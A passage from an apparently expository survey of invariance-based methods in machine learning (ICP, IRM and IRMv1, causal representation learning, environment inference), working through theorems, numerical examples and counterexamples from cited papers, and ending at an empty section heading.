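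An empty report also satisfies this guarantee. With a single environment, the report should always be empty, because the distribution of Y matches itself and so the empty set passes the test. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes the method could identify from unlimited data.

Finding every cause of Y requires environments that differ in the right ways. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that it is enough if, for each variable other than Y, some environment changes that variable alone, either by fixing it at a value other than its usual average or by changing the amount of its noise. One extra environment is also enough if it randomly disturbs the noise of all the variables except Y at once. In some graphs, changing just one variable is enough, provided that it is a parent of Y that all the other parents influence directly and that the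 coefficients are not finely tuned. The method can fail when they are. For example, if Y is the sum of two causes and one of them tends to cancel the other, an intervention on either may leave the distribution of Y unchanged.

Peters and colleagues tested the procedure on yeast, using measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes. One environment was 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other was 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They held back a third of the deletions at a time to check the results on strains the procedure had not used. When the procedure identified gene A as a cause of gene B, they looked at the strain without A and counted a success if B's activity was in the top or bottom 1% of its ordinary range. Of the eight pairs they could check, six were successes. Random guessing would succeed 9.2% of the time, and the top eight pairs from each of four other methods contained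 one or two successes.

Eight pairs is a small sample, and the check also counts indirect causes. The success rate fell to 9 of 21 pairs when models that fitted less well were accepted. Still, the held-back deletion data confirmed the cause that invariance picked out in six of the eight original pairs.

Environments can also come from observational data. Peters and colleagues studied what causes pupils to get a university degree, using data on 4,739 American school pupils. They split the pupils by whether they lived more than ten miles from a four-year college. The guarantee still holds for this split because where pupils live is not a consequence of whether they later graduate. The procedure accepted 1,565 of 8,192 possible sets of variables and identified two causes, the pupil's test score and having a father without a degree, though nobody can run the experiment that would check this result.

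### An example with three variables

ICP is hard to apply to photographs. The number of sets to test doubles with each added candidate variable, so twenty candidates give more than a million sets. No subset of the pixels contains the animal without the background, either. Suppose a camera records two numbers, X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂, where only X₁ is a cause of the label. Selecting one or both of these numbers never isolates X₁, but half their sum equals X₁. A method for photographs therefore has to construct new features as well as select among existing ones, and Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to do this.

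They motivate it with an example that has the same structure as the dairy farm:

X₁ ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁, its cause, and X₂, its effect. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20. The best linear predictor gives these weights to its inputs:

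| Inputs | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The last row follows from a standard rule for combining two noisy estimates, which weights each by the inverse of its error variance. As an estimate of Y, X₁ has error variance σ² and X₂ has error variance 1. X₁ therefore gets weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ gets σ²/(σ² + 1), and both weights change with the environment. Only the predictor that uses X₁ alone has the same weight in every environment.

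Ordinary training, or ERM, on an equal mixture of the two environments gives weights of 0.0625 on X₁ and 0.9375 on X₂. The average squared error of this predictor is below 1 in both environments, while that of the invariant predictor is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The invariant predictor does better only if the variance of the noise in Y falls below about 0.88, or if something disturbs X₂. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, an intervention sets X₂ to a million, which makes the ERM predictor wrong by more than 900,000 and leaves the invariant one unaffected. Relying only on causes therefore makes predictions much less accurate under familiar conditions, but protects against changes that may never happen.

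ICP returns no causes in this example. It requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment, but the noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects every set, including {X₁}. IRM requires only that the average of Y, given the features, stay the same.

### From the IRM objective to IRMv1

Let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e, Φ the representation and w the classifier that uses it. The IRM objective is:

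minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The sum favors accurate predictors, and the condition requires Φ and w to form an invariant predictor. Checking the condition for a single Φ means training a new classifier in every environment, so searching over all representations this way is impractical.

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. The obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment, but it behaves badly at exactly the point one wants to reach. If Φ shrinks X₂ almost to nothing, the best classifier multiplies it by a huge number to restore it, so the distance grows as Φ approaches the right answer and drops suddenly when X₂ disappears. They therefore measure the slope of the error instead, which changes smoothly. They also fix w at the number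 1, since Φ can absorb any rescaling. The result is IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

Φ now outputs the prediction itself. The gradient measures how quickly the error would change if one multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1. If the gradient is zero in an environment, no small rescaling would improve the predictions there. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

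In the three-variable example, the gradient for squared error is twice the average of Φ(Φ − Y). For the ERM predictor it is about +0.59 when σ² = 10 and −0.59 when σ² = 20, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. For X₁ alone it is zero in both. The pairs of weights that make the gradient zero in one environment form an ellipse. Only two predictors make it zero in both environments, the one that uses X₁ with weight 1 and the one that ignores both inputs. X₁ has the lower error of the two, so two environments are enough to single out the cause. But the error summed over both environments is 30 for X₁ and about 1.9 for the ERM predictor, so IRMv1 ranks X₁ higher only if the penalty weight λ is above roughly 41.

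### The linear theorem and its price

For more than three variables, Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem about when invariance in the training environments extends to all environments. They assume that the label depends on hidden variables Z₁ through a fixed linear rule, Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and is independent of Z₁. Other hidden variables, Z₂, may depend on Z₁ and the noise in any way, and this dependence may differ between environments. The recorded data is a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ from which some linear formula can recover Z₁.

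Let d be the number of recorded inputs and r the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent directions in the data that it keeps. Suppose a linear representation of rank r yields an invariant predictor in the training environments. The predictor is then invariant in all environments, provided that there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments and that they are in what the paper calls linear general position. Roughly, this means that each environment supplies an equation that the others do not already imply.

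The theorem requires only a stable linear relation between Z₁ and Y, so Z₁ need not cause Y. By itself, the result shows that invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. Identifying causes also requires the full set of environments to include every intervention that leaves Y's own mechanism unchanged.

The number of environments needed can be large. With 10,000 inputs and a representation of rank 100, the formula requires more than 9,900 + 100 = 10,000 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic, and it is in the three-variable example, where the formula requires more than three environments but two suffice. They also ran simulations with 20 inputs, 10 from causes and 10 from effects, for which the formula requires more than 12 environments. IRMv1 had only three, yet it estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or ICP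 in all eight versions of the simulation. Later work proved lower bounds on the number required, so three environments can't be enough for every problem.

Networks that classify photographs are nonlinear, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a version of the theorem for the nonlinear case. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved one in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* by assuming more about the hidden variables. Given the label and the environment, these variables must follow a distribution from a broad class called the general exponential family, and there must be no unobserved common causes. Their method first recovers the hidden variables up to simple transformations, then identifies which of them directly cause the label, and then trains a classifier on those. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the shape of distributions that nobody observes.

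### Recovering hidden variables

Lu and colleagues' approach belongs to causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables, and the causal links between them, from raw data such as pixels. The central difficulty is that different sets of hidden variables can produce identical data. On the dairy farm, milk is feed plus noise. A model whose hidden variables are feed and the noise, with no causal link between them, would generate the same records as a model whose hidden variables are feed and milk.

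von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, proved that enough environments remove this ambiguity. They place no restriction on the form of the causal equations, or on the process that turns hidden variables into data, except that the process must be smooth and reversible. But they need several other things:

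- The researcher knows how many hidden variables there are.
- For each hidden variable, there are two environments in which a perfect intervention changes that variable and no other, in two different ways.
- The researcher knows which environments form a pair, but not which variable the pair targets.

A system of ten hidden variables therefore needs at least twenty carefully matched environments. With only two hidden variables, ordinary data and one intervention on each are enough, unless the distributions happen to be finely tuned to one another. The interventions must be perfect because a soft one might change only the noise in milk, and the rival model, in which that noise is a hidden variable, could fit the change equally well.

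The method recovers a list of variables in arbitrary order, each on an arbitrary scale. If one of the true variables is temperature, the list contains a quantity that always rises or always falls as temperature rises, but nothing indicates that it is temperature or where zero degrees lies. The recovered causal graph has the same arbitrary labels. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no amount of data from interventions can reduce this ambiguity. A measure of how strongly each variable influences another is still useful, because it is the same under every relabelling and rescaling. Their experiments confirm the theory only on simulated systems of two or three variables.

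Other papers relax these conditions. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the graph without knowing the number of hidden variables, using at most one intervention on each. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, allow interventions that affect several unknown variables at once, and show that the number of interventions need only grow logarithmically. They also give guarantees for finite data, whereas most earlier results assume infinite data. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) argues for also dropping the requirement that interventions be perfect. In genetics, for example, common techniques turn a gene's activity up or down without disconnecting it from the genes that regulate it.

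A less ambitious goal is to separate what stays fixed from what varies, without separating individual variables. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on pairs of altered copies of a picture, such as two different crops, and learns to give both copies the same representation. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines content as whatever the alterations leave unchanged and style as whatever they may change. It assumes that the hidden variables are continuous, that every style variable has some chance of changing, and that the picture depends on content and style through a smooth, reversible process. Under these conditions, training recovers the content up to an invertible transformation, so the representation contains all the information in the content and no more, but it may mix the content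 variables together.

Their experiments with computer-generated pictures show how much the result depends on the alterations. Each picture contained one of seven objects, such as a cow or a horse, against a coloured background. When the two copies were small crops, the network retained the background colour perfectly (a score of 1.00) but predicted the type of object no better than guessing (0.14, or one in seven). When the researchers also distorted the colours, the scores reversed, to 1.00 for the object and 0.02 for the background colour. The same theorem covers both results. A small crop usually still shows the background, so the background is the invariant feature under cropping. Someone would think to distort the colours only if they already wanted the network to recognize objects.

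### Invariance without causes

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, found that about 30 published results in this field are special cases of one theorem. The theorem applies when a researcher knows that certain sets of observations share some property of a group of hidden variables, such as their exact values or their distribution. A representation recovers the group, up to an invertible transformation of those variables, if it preserves the property and keeps all the information about the group. The theorem also requires that the property fail if the representation depends on any other hidden variable. Hidden variables that vary generally cannot be recovered unless they are independent of the ones that stay fixed.

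This theorem is not about causes, which Yao and colleagues show with an operation they call a "nintervention". They simulated three variables in a causal chain, as when feed affects milk and milk affects butter. They then replaced the middle variable with fresh random values while the last one continued to follow the old values. No physical intervention could do this. It would be like replacing the milk and still getting butter made from the original milk. But the operation leaves the distributions of the first and last variables unchanged, and a standard method for causal representation learning still recovered those two. The learned representation explained 86% of the variation in the first variable and 87% in the last, but only 7% in the middle one.

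The word "causal" tends to be used for two separate tasks: finding the hidden variables and finding which of them causes which. The first requires only a suitable kind of invariance, while the second usually requires genuine interventions or further assumptions about the graph. A method can therefore separate a cow from its background without learning anything about causes, so its success is not evidence that the features it found are causal.

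### Agents that adapt must have learned causes

The theorems above are about finding causes in data from several environments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead consider an agent that already performs well in many environments, and prove that it must have learned the causes.

The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The decision must not change the parts of the environment that affect the payoff, so diagnosing a patient qualifies but treating one doesn't. The environment can shift by any fixed rule that changes a variable regardless of the values of the others, such as adding five degrees to every temperature. Random mixtures of such shifts are also allowed. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. The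 theorem assumes that some shifts alter the best decision and that the payoff function is known. Then, except in finely tuned cases, the agent's optimal decisions under all these shifts determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff, including variables the agent never observes.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a simplified example, suppose that under shift A, acting is better than waiting by an unknown average amount a. Shift B fixes every relevant variable, so we can calculate from the payoff function that waiting is better by 2. If A occurs with probability p and B otherwise, an optimal agent switches from waiting to acting when pa = 2(1 − p). If it switches at p = 0.4, then a is 3. Repeating this with many pairs of shifts gives enough equations to solve for the graph and the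 probabilities.

Real agents are not optimal, but if an agent's payoff is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, one can still recover an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to agents whose decisions do change the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up paper on that case.

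The demanding assumption is that the agent copes with shifts in every relevant variable. No existing system has been shown to do this, and an agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the graph. The agent has "learned" the graph only in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as a causal model. The model need not exist inside the agent in any form a person could read.

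Unlike the results on hidden variables, this theorem recovers named variables, because the researcher names them when listing the shifts. It also does not determine the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision for any payoff that depends on its variables.

### From causes to human concepts

A variable that a theorem recovers on an arbitrary scale may still lack the boundaries that make it a human concept. Fever, for example, starts at a certain body temperature. A method that recovers body temperature up to rescaling ranks patients in the right order or exactly the reverse, but its output does not mark where fever begins.

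Theorems that recover only a group of variables leave more undetermined, because they don't separate the variables within the group. Suppose an animal's outline and hide both stay fixed while the background varies. A representation that mixes outline and hide then satisfies the theorem as well as one that keeps them apart. A classifier built on the mixed representation would ignore the background, but it might still rely on hide where people rely on shape. Separating the two would require an environment that changes one without the other, such as pictures of repainted animals.

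Whether the causes of a label are features that people use depends on what the label records. If it records the animal's species, according to a DNA test, then the animal's outline is an effect of the label. Some interventions disguise one animal as another, so a predictor that has to be invariant under all possible interventions cannot use the outline. If the label is instead the word that a person writes after looking at a picture, then whatever leads that person to write "cow" is a direct cause of the label. When human judgment produces the labels in this way, a method that finds their causes also finds the features people use, which is the most direct route from causes to shared concepts.

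It also works only if the people who write the labels agree. ICP assumes that the equation for Y is the same in every environment, and when Y is a person's verdict, that equation describes how the person judges. If annotators in one country count water buffalo as cows and annotators in another don't, the equation differs between the two environments, and the procedure will usually reject every set of features and return nothing. IRM has the same problem, because the average label for a picture of a buffalo differs between the countries. So when labels come from people, these theorems assume a shared concept, and only a study of people can establish whether they share it.

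## Theorems and counterexamples in which invariance fails

What IRM discards depends on how the environments differ. Under some common differences it discards nothing, although Lopez-Paz wants it to discard every correlation that is specific to an environment. Other common differences cause it to discard features that people are right to use.

### Sources that differ only in their inputs

Suppose two collections of pictures come from one large population, and each over-represents certain pictures. One has extra beaches and the other has extra pastures. Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of pictures and labels in the population, and let wₑ(x) measure how strongly source e over-represents picture x. Then

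Pₑ(x, y) = wₑ(x) P(x, y)

Dividing by the source's own distribution of pictures, wₑ(x) P(x), gives

Pₑ(y | x) = wₑ(x) P(x, y) / [wₑ(x) P(x)] = P(y | x)

The weights cancel because they depend only on the picture. The whole picture, including the ground, therefore predicts the label in the same way in both sources, and a representation Φ that keeps every feature is already invariant. No other representation contains more information, so none can predict better. IRM is meant to find the most accurate invariant predictor, but here that is the same predictor ordinary training (ERM) is meant to find, so the invariance constraint has no effect.

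In the example of the two countries where cows make up 80% and 90% of the green pictures, a Φ that keeps only the ground's colour fails IRM's test. But if the animal's outline determines the label, a Φ that keeps both the outline and the ground's colour passes, because every cow-shaped animal is a cow in both countries, whatever it stands on.

Statisticians call this kind of difference covariate shift. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues proved in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) that under covariate shift, ERM and IRM reach the same solution with unlimited data and need similar amounts of data to get near it. When a nuisance feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. In the linear and polynomial models they studied, IRM comes close to the right predictor in these cases, given enough environments.

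Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty at the end of their paper, in an invented conversation between two graduate students, Eric and Irma, about when invariance is worth having. Eric argues that in most supervised learning the label is whatever a human annotator wrote after looking at the picture. Dataset builders often have several annotators label each picture, which makes the label nearly a fixed function of the picture. If all the sources share this process, P(Y | X) hardly changes between them, and Irma concludes that ERM has a good chance of succeeding.

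If the label is exactly a fixed function of the picture, then weighting by label is also weighting by picture. Two sources that contain the same pictures in different proportions can then differ only by weights on the input, even if cows stand on grass far more often in one of them. So when annotators agree, which is when labels best tie causes to shared concepts, the invariance constraint has no effect.

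The students list ways in which ERM could still go wrong. The sources may cover different pictures, or there may be too little data. A network with more parameters than examples can fit its training set in many ways, and training tends to find a simple one. A large green area is easier to detect than the shape of a cow, so the simple solution may use the grass. Eric expects invariance to help here, because comparing environments would show that the grass varies. The reweighting argument doesn't rule this out, since Eric's claim is about which solution the algorithm finds among several that fit.

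### Labels that the core feature settles

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked how a classifier performs on pictures that its training sources did not cover. They call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known. They hold that most datasets with human labels are like this. For example, a person labelling a coloured digit looks at its shape and ignores the colour. They allow an exception for blurred objects, where annotators may rely on the background instead. These claims about how annotators label are plausible, but they are assumed rather than measured.

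Their main example has two features. The outline is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and the ground is 1 for green and 0 for sand. The label always equals the outline. The ground usually matches the label, at a rate that differs between environments. Suppose a classifier adds the outline to half the ground value and answers "cow" if the total exceeds 0.75. A cow on sand scores 1 and a camel on grass scores 0.5, so the classifier is right about every combination of animal and ground. It is therefore optimal in every environment at once and counts as invariant. But in a new environment where the ground has a greenness of 2, a camel also scores 1, and the classifier calls it a cow.

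Any classifier that gives the outline more weight than the ground has zero error in training, but only one that gives the ground no weight is safe everywhere. Adding environments, even infinitely many, doesn't narrow the choice as long as the ground is always 0 or 1. In the linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, each new environment does remove some of the wrong solutions. But that theorem concerns predicting a quantity, whereas a classifier only needs a line that puts cases on the correct side, and many lines do so.

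Ahuja and colleagues prove three results about this setting:

- If later environments contain only combinations of features that occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even when the classifier uses the ground.
- If the nuisance features can go beyond their training range, both methods can fail.
- If the core features can also take new values, and the two classes were clearly separated in training, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success. Many dividing lines fit the training data, and a new animal may fall between them.

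Their remedy for the second case is an information bottleneck, which selects the accurate predictor whose representation carries the least information. Suppose the ground matches the outline 90% of the time. Keeping both features takes 1.47 bits and keeping the outline alone takes 1 bit, both with zero error. Keeping the ground alone also takes 1 bit but gives 10% error. The bottleneck therefore selects the outline without comparing environments. In a simulation of this kind with three environments, ERM had an error of 42% and IRM 45%, and adding the bottleneck to either reduced the error to zero. With six environments, the error was 2% for ERM with the bottleneck but 43% for IRM with the bottleneck.

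Compression alone fails in other cases. If the label depends on two core features together, with some noise, and a single nuisance feature tracks the label more closely, the nuisance feature is both shorter to store and more accurate in training. Comparing environments excludes it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend using both compression and invariance when it is unclear which case applies.

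The proof that compression works covers only linear predictors. As in Goodman's problem, a nonlinear rule that uses the outline inside the training range and the ground outside it takes exactly as many bits on the training data as a rule that uses the outline everywhere.

The coin game has the same structure as the outline example. A description of the whole state, including the coin and the wall, predicts reward identically in every level, so requiring invariance does not by itself make a learner ignore the wall. Levels with the coin elsewhere would distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the wall, but once they are in the training set, ordinary training would also tend to favour the coin.

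### Useful features that the constraint rejects

The opposite error occurs when the label is not made from the input. Irma gives the example of predicting a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray. The tumour affects the X-ray, but the biopsy result is produced without it. She expects invariance to help with problems like this, where the inputs are effects of the label. Invariance can also do harm in these problems, as a simple calculation shows.

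Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people who have a disease and is absent in 90% of those who don't. Doctors call these rates its sensitivity and specificity. Take 1,000 patients at each of two clinics:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 100 |
| Of these, patients with the symptom | 450 | 90 |
| Patients without the disease | 500 | 900 |
| Of these, patients with the symptom | 50 | 90 |
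| Share of patients with the symptom who have the disease | 90% | 50% |

The average label among patients with the symptom is 0.9 at one clinic and 0.5 at the other, so a representation that keeps the symptom is not invariant. Dropping the symptom doesn't help, since the average label among all patients is 0.5 at the first clinic and 0.1 at the second. If the symptom is the only input, no invariant predictor exists. The practical penalty in IRMv1 would still be zero for a predictor that outputs zero for everybody. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this predictor passes the check on linear classifiers although it isn't invariant.

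Doctors rightly use such symptoms anyway. At both clinics, the disease produces the symptom in the same way, and the symptom is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy. A doctor who sees the symptom can therefore multiply the local odds of disease by nine. The odds go from 1:1 to 9:1 at the first clinic and from 1:9 to 1:1 at the second. The constraint checks the probability of the label (disease) given the feature (symptom), which differs between the clinics, even though the probability of the feature given the label is the same at both.

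The error is smaller when the feature is more decisive. With a sensitivity and specificity of 99.9%, the two shares would be 99.9% and 99.1%. A clear view of a cow's outline is about this decisive, so a difference in how common cows are would hardly matter, though it would matter for a distant animal in fog.

Another test requires the features to have the same distribution in every environment, given the label. This test accepts the symptom but rejects causes whose frequency varies. Even if smoking raises the risk of a disease equally everywhere, the share of smokers among the sick depends on how many people smoke. To choose the right test for a feature, you have to know whether it is a cause or an effect of the label, which is the kind of fact that comparing environments was supposed to reveal. Another option is to add the clinic's rate of disease to the inputs. This restores invariance,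 much as recording what each gardener wants does for weeds, but someone then has to measure the rate at every new clinic.

### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which prevalence can't cause trouble, because the share of each label is the same everywhere. For a label y of +1 or −1, nature draws two groups of hidden features:

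core features ~ Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c²

nuisance features ~ Gaussian with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ²

The data is a reversible function of both groups of features. Only the mean μₑ and variance σₑ² of the nuisance features change with the environment. In this model the label causes the nuisance features, so their correlation with it is not spurious in the statistician's sense, which is why Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious".

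When the reversible function is linear and there are more environments than nuisance dimensions, every useful linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the nuisance features, except in finely tuned cases. When there are no more environments than nuisance dimensions, and the environments' means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses nuisance features, and has lower training error than the intended predictor. IRM minimizes training error among the solutions that satisfy the constraint, so its optimum will also use nuisance features.

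An example with invented numbers shows how a nuisance feature can get past an invariance requirement. Suppose there are two nuisance features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. Each is measured as a difference from the average, with random variation of variance 1.

| Average for cows | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Country B | +1 | +3 | +4 |
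| Country C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Camels have the same averages with the signs reversed. Greenness and brightness each fail the test across A and B, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both countries. If the outline has an average of +2 for cows and −2 for camels, again with variance 1, a classifier that uses only the outline gets 2.3% of training pictures wrong, and one that uses only the sum gets 0.2% wrong. Both satisfy the constraint, but the second uses nothing about the animal itself, and it gets 92% of pictures wrong in country C. Training on C as well would have revealed the problem, because the number of countries (three) would then have exceeded the number of nuisance features (two).

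This result is less demanding than the earlier linear theorem in one respect, because the number of environments depends on the number of nuisance dimensions, not the number of pixels. Fifty nuisance dimensions require 51 environments whether a picture has a thousand pixels or a million. But the requirement is now necessary. Photographs vary in lighting, season, camera, angle and many other ways, and few datasets have a separate source for each. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several proposed alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in error between environments.

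A stronger result holds for nonlinear functions. The proof uses a predictor that relies on the core features alone near the training environments and uses the nuisance features as ERM would everywhere else. With enough nuisance dimensions, almost no training data falls outside the first region. In one version with 80 dimensions, the predictor differs from the ideal one on fewer than 1 in 20,000 training inputs, and its invariance penalty is similarly small. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, it matches ERM on nearly every input. If the nuisance features' correlations with the label have also reversed strongly enough there, its error rate can be around 97.5% or higher.

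This is a mathematical version of the rule that sorts animals by outline in the training countries and by something else abroad. The theorem shows that such a rule exists and that the training objective barely penalizes it, but not that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would find it. Excluding the rule by data alone requires environments that nearly cover the range of nuisance features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that one could then expect ERM to work just as well.

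### A penalty that passes the wrong predictor

Even with enough environments, the practical version of IRM can give a different answer from the exact one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), using an example with two input bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁, which represents a digit's shape, is a copy of Y that is flipped 10% of the time in every environment. X₂, which represents the digit's colour, is a copy of Y that is flipped 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

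They compared ERM, exact IRM, and the linear form of IRM, which is what IRMv1 becomes when the weight on its penalty is infinitely large. The figures are half the average squared error:

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

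(The predictions they list for ERM in fact give a test loss of about 0.30, which leaves the order unchanged.) The linear form does worse than ERM, although it is meant to remove the reliance on colour. Raising the penalty weight makes the result worse, because the solution moves steadily from ERM's towards the linear form's.

Exact IRM requires that, among inputs that get the same output, the average label be the same in every environment. Only two predictors pass, one that uses the shape and one that always outputs zero. The linear form checks only a single average in each environment, which shows whether multiplying all the predictions by some number would reduce the error. A predictor can therefore pass if its overconfidence on some inputs balances its underconfidence on others.

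By symmetry, a predictor here needs only two numbers, its output a when both bits are +1 and its output b when only the shape is. For these environments the condition is

0.9a² − 0.9a + 0.1b² + 0.1b + β(−0.8a² + a + 0.8b² − b) = 0

where β is the rate at which colour is wrong. If it holds for two values of β, both parts must be zero, and it then holds for every β. The predictor that uses only the shape, a = b = 0.8, satisfies it. So does a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which relies heavily on colour and has a lower error in training. More environments can't remove this solution, because it passes in all of them. Kamath and colleagues find that the linear form keeps choosing it however many environments one adds with β below 0.28.

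The failure in this example affects only confidence. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, because shape is the stronger signal, and are right 90% of the time in the test environment. The failure also depends on the flip rates. With the rates Arjovsky and colleagues used for their coloured digits, where shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour 10% or 20%, the linear form finds the right predictor.

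In another construction for exact IRM, two features are each invariant, but no invariant predictor can use both, and the feature with the lower training error has the higher error in the worst environment. So invariance does not always determine which of two stable features to use, and choosing by training error may be a mistake. Exact IRM is also fragile with real data, because estimated frequencies are never quite equal and an exact constraint therefore tends to exclude every useful predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed three environments' flip rates by half a percentage point or less to imitate sampling error, the linear form of IRM returned only the predictor that always outputs zero.

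They also ask when invariance in the training environments extends to unseen ones. They treat each environment as a value of a parameter, such as the rate β, that determines the joint distribution of inputs and labels. If the distribution is only assumed to change continuously with the parameter, invariance in training doesn't guarantee invariance elsewhere. A predictor trained on every value in the first quarter of the range may be invariant there and fail on later values, because the distribution can start to change in a new way. If the distribution is an analytic function of the parameter, meaning that its behaviour on any small interval fixes its behaviour everywhere (as with polynomials), and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, then training on almost any two values is enough for exact IRM to ensure invariance across the range. Their guarantee for the linear form requires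 training on a continuous interval of values.

The result shows that anyone who trusts an invariance found in two environments is assuming that one smooth law governs all the others. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, similarly treats the main scientific question about these methods as whether the chosen environments identify the invariant predictor at all.

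### Inferring the environments

All these results assume that somebody has recorded which source each example came from. Often nobody has, and researchers have tried to recover the sources from the pooled data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model with ERM on the pooled data.
2. Sort the examples into two environments so that the model's relation to the label differs between them as much as possible.
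3. Train a new model with an invariance method on those two environments.

If the first model sorts animals by the colour of the ground, the second step puts cows on grass and camels on sand into one environment, and cows on sand and camels on grass into the other. Green ground then indicates a cow in the first environment and a camel in the second, while the animal's outline indicates the same species in both. This contrast is much larger than 80% against 90%, which is why inferred environments can work better than real ones.

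The method depends on the first model having learned the nuisance feature, and Creager and colleagues note that the guarantee requires prior knowledge of either that feature or a model that relies on it. If the first model had learned the animal's outline instead, the second step would separate the examples by whether the outline agrees with the label, and the third step would train a model to ignore the outline.

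Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can avoid this dependence. Their counterexample has two binary features and a binary label. In the pooled data, the first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time, independently of each other once you know the label. Two different histories produce exactly this data, if each environment supplies half of it:

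| | First feature agrees with the label | Second feature agrees with the label | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% | the first |
| History 2 | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments | the second |

An algorithm given only the pooled data gets the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different answers, even though the right answer for one history is wrong for the other. With the environment labels, IRM identifies the correct feature in each. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such pooled distribution, some other process generates the same data with different invariant features.

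They illustrated this with two versions of a coloured-digit dataset. In one, the label follows the digit's shape and the link to colour varies. In the other, the label follows the colour and the link to shape varies. Test accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Label follows shape | Label follows colour |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Creager and colleagues' inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
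| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference succeeds on the first dataset because the feature that ERM learns there is the nuisance feature. It fails on the second because ERM has mostly learned the right one. The algorithm has a built-in assumption that the easy, strongly predictive feature is the wrong one. This fits many of the examples that researchers worry about, such as grass and cows, but it is still an assumption about which features people want.

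A similar result holds for graph data, such as molecules. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) describes two environments. The core part of a graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both, while the nuisance part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, both parts disagree 20% of the time, so they cannot be distinguished by their relation to the label. In tests, two methods that infer environments did worse than ERM.

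Lin and colleagues propose using an additional variable recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a satellite photograph, and learning how to divide the data according to it. They give conditions on this variable that are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. The variable must carry information about how the nuisance features vary, and it must not reveal anything about the label beyond what the core features do. Dates and coordinates are easy to record, so this takes less human work than making environments by hand, but someone still has to judge that the variable is suitable.

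### When the search itself is too hard

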